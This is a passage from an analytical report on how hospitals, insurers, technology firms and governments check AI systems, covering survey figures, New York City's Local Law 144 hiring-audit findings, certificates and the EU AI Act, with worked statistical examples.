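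Small differences in counting can change the headline figure. MedTech Dive reports a *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey in which 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) gives 44 per cent for in-house evaluations. Chang and colleagues' figure for accuracy checks in the same year was 80 per cent. The lower figures are close to Chang and colleagues' results for all or most models, so the gap probably reflects what the studies counted rather than what hospitals did.

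Half the hospitals did not reply. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but no weighting can correct for hospitals that did not reply because they had little to report. If the hospitals that did not reply used AI as often but checked it for bias half as often, the true figure would be about 56 per cent instead of 74. A hospital that looked through 50 old records and one that followed thousands of patients would also both count as having "evaluated" their AI. The large differences between sites in the sepsis studies suggest that a superficial local check could miss a serious problem.

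About 74 per cent of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The survey does not show whether sharing responsibility helps catch more faults or leads each body to assume that another has done the work.

These figures are already dated, because hospitals have since adopted generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) is based on the 2025 survey, to which 55 per cent of hospitals replied. It found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. Seventy-three per cent of hospitals used it to write notes from recorded consultations, and 32 per cent used it to run a chatbot for patients. The study did not measure whether hospitals evaluated these tools, so the national figures on checking describe the older technology.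 Among hospitals with a patient chatbot, 83 per cent obtained it only from sources other than their records supplier, so the hospital, like the retailer, has to make sure the parts work together.

### Health insurers

In Humphreys (2025), *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, insurance regulators in 16 states used their legal powers of examination to survey large health insurers. An insurer with poor controls could not ignore this survey as easily as a hospital could ignore a voluntary one. Of the 93 companies that completed it, 86 used AI or planned to use or explore it.

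| Question | Yes | No | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does your company test for bias in algorithmic outcomes? | 63 | 21 | 75 per cent |
| Does your company test for model drift? | 63 | 25 | 72 per cent |
| Does your company conduct audits on its AI/ML models? | 59 | 25 | 70 per cent |
| Does it apply statistical methods to infer protected class characteristics? | 32 | 52 | 38 per cent |

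Nearly 92 per cent of the insurers had governance principles based on the regulators' own, so roughly one in five had principles but did not audit its models. Some of these may not have had any models to audit yet, because the survey also covered companies that were only planning or exploring the use of AI.

An insurer needs to know or estimate its members' race to test whether a model treats racial groups differently. At least 31 of the 63 companies that tested outcomes for bias (first row of the table) did not use statistics to infer characteristics such as race (last row). Their "yes" answers do not show whether they had the information on file or tested only for differences by age and sex.

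Of the companies, 69 documented the accuracy of their models' outcomes, but only 53 documented tests for unfair discrimination. Part of the gap may exist because accuracy affects insurers' profits as well as their customers.

### Technology companies

No comparable national survey covers companies that build AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work, published up to August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 people on average, and 28 used surveys, which averaged about 200 respondents. Such samples are useful for learning why companies skip a test, but they give poor estimates of how many do.

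Organisations' checks on AI systems have fairly clearly become more systematic. In studies from before 2022, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public scandal, and some found a bias by accident. In studies since 2023, more practitioners describe established procedures, specialist staff and internal records of failures that users reported. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Repeat interviews are better evidence of change than a comparison of different samples, though the interviewees may also have learned what they were expected to say.

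Training and support have lagged behind awareness. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often lack the expertise to do the work, that documentation standards differ between teams, and that records fall out of date as models change. Very few of the studies included participants from Asia, so the review contains little evidence about companies there.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law doesn't cover the retailer's support assistant, but it might cover software that ranks applicants for its warehouse in Queens.

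The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with it, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

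#### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. Because coverage depends on how the tool is used, one company could need an audit while another with identical software does not.

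The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. Of the 391 employers, 18 posted audits. The public record doesn't show how many employers had covered tools, so the compliance rate could be one in two (if 36 had them) or one in 20 (if 360 did).

Employers also have reasons not to publish an audit. Fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, while a published audit with a poor ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Some employers may therefore have carried out an audit and decided not to post it, in which case the published audits would show better results than the unpublished ones.

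#### What the published audits measure

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. About 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96 per cent of 386 individual ratios were above 0.8. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 71 per cent of reports would contain at least one such ratio (1 − 0.96^30). Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups.

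A more serious problem is missing data. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors left these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

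In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27 per cent. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60 per cent. With the men's rate still at 50 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, although the published figure would be 0.8.

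If the applicants of unknown background had all belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Such an extreme case would be rare. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent. Even so, a reported ratio just above 0.8 gives little reassurance when many applicants' backgrounds are unknown.

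Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows invented test data where real data are too scarce, and 16 per cent of reports used such data. In some of these, the auditor had given fictitious applicants random scores. An audit can also pool data from several employers, so a company may publish results based on few or none of its own decisions.

Combining results from different jobs can completely hide a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The software advances 60 men and 30 women for the first, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the combined figures are 90 men and 90 women, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not address this difference between combined and job-level ratios.

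Employers did not always renew their audits. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Others may have existed, because employers sometimes replaced an old audit with the new one, and the city keeps no central archive.

#### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the responsible department waited for complaints. When the state's auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls never reached that department.

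City staff had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. Because the documents were the same, the difference came from how each team checked them. The city had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office. The retailer could make a similar comparison by giving 30 of its approved risk assessments to a second reviewer who has not seen the first decision.

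The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to submit every audit to a public archive in a standard format. That would solve the problem of finding audits, but the city would still need a way to identify employers that use covered tools and have submitted nothing.

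### Public agencies' own systems

Governments also set rules for the AI they use themselves. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-24-10, that required federal agencies to assess systems affecting people's rights or safety. Its replacement from April 2025, M-25-21, has a single category of "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. For these systems, an agency must:

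- test the system before deployment, under conditions close to its real use
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and possible adverse effects after release
- train the people who operate the system
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
- give affected people a remedy or an appeal where appropriate
- consult users and the public

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but has to justify the waiver in writing.

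This goes well beyond Local Law 144, since it covers the whole life of a system and provides for shutting it down. But it has a similar weakness, because each agency decides which of its own uses are high-impact. Agencies publish inventories of their AI, but an entry marked "tested" shows only that an official recorded a test, and someone would have to examine the test to judge its quality.

A state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to disclose the AI they use (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully, or they may simply have bought more software. An auditor could find out which by comparing the list with purchase records. A year earlier, the Comptroller had found that the state government also lacked an effective AI governance framework.

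### Certificates and transparency scores

A supplier may tell the retailer that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, objectives and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work and try to improve it. An outside body checks whether the organisation has such a system and follows it.

The certificate does not mean that any particular product is safe. A supplier could faithfully follow a sound procedure for setting test thresholds and still set the one for refunds much too low. The retailer should therefore ask which parts of the company the certificate covers, when the auditor last visited, and what the tests of the product itself found. The first two answers show whether the certificate is relevant, and the retailer needs the third as evidence for its own decision.

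In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. According to HIT Consultant (2026), it covers governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring safety performance, and transparency and training. Because it applies to the organisation that uses the AI, it reflects local conditions more closely than a supplier's certificate does. Differences in those conditions made the sepsis model perform differently from one hospital to the next.

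Other outsiders score how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers of large models out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies, so the fall does not prove that the same developers became more secretive. A company that disclosed a poor safety result in full could outscore one that kept a good result private, so the retailer can use such an index to see which developers publish more information, but not to choose the safest model.

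### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act makes many of these practices a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, medical diagnosis and critical infrastructure. As Irigoyen and colleagues explain, the provider must run a documented risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them through design and controls, tell users about any that remain, and test the system. Before selling the system in the EU, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which covers requirements including data quality, human oversight and robustness. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

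Deployers have separate duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, monitor the system in use, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. The retailer would have these duties if it used another company's software to rank job applicants in Dublin. Its support assistant would probably count as limited-risk, so the retailer would mainly have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system.

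The EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Deployers therefore need to check which date applies to their systems. Because of the long delay, there is little experience yet of how these duties work in practice.

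### Whether required checks change behaviour

Critics argue that compulsory checks mostly produce paperwork, and there is evidence for this. Some practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review feared that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise. Studies of finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. In an extreme case, New York's random test scores produced a document that looked like an audit but contained almost no information about bias.

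Other evidence suggests that rules do change what people work on. European practitioners often said they knew about these issues because of data protection law. Privacy, which has the most established regulation, came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. German practitioners described formal requirements to explain a model's output, which they attributed partly to regulation and partly to customers and company policy. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Regulation may explain these findings, but public attention to AI grew over the same years, and interviews cannot separate the effects of the two.

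In Utah's prescription pilot, physicians' reviews of the first renewals led the state to tighten its rules. The reviews assessed individual decisions, and an official had the power to act on the results. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, employers could publish pooled ratios, and nobody had to respond to a bad one. The law's poor record is therefore a reason to doubt audits of that kind, but not audits in general.

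None of this work links a framework, an audit or a certificate to a measured fall in harm, and evidence of changed behaviour does not show that harm fell. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of what practitioners do and think, rather than of what happened to the people their systems affected, and only two of the studies used controlled experiments. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot know whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Chang and colleagues also leave open how different frameworks contribute to effective evaluation.

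A simple comparison of certified organisations with others would not show whether certification reduces harm. Suppose large hospitals have one harmful AI error per 10,000 uses and small ones have three, and that certification makes no difference to either. If 80 per cent of certified hospitals are large, but only 20 per cent of the others are, the certified group will average 1.4 errors and the rest 2.6. Certification would seem to cut harm by almost half. The comparison can also be biased against certification, because a hospital that starts to monitor its systems will find errors it used to miss, and its recorded harm will rise.

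A better study would randomly choose which hospitals receive help to meet the standard this year and which wait until next year. Reviewers who did not know which group a hospital was in would then read the same number of patient records from each hospital. They would need about 10,800 independent records per group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in harmful errors from 2 to 1.5 per cent of cases. But records from the same hospital resemble each other. If the reviewers read 500 records per hospital and only 1 per cent of the variation lay between hospitals, each group would need six times as many records, or about 65,000 from 130 hospitals. That is a large trial, but 2,351 hospitals answered the 2025 survey, so there are enough to run it.
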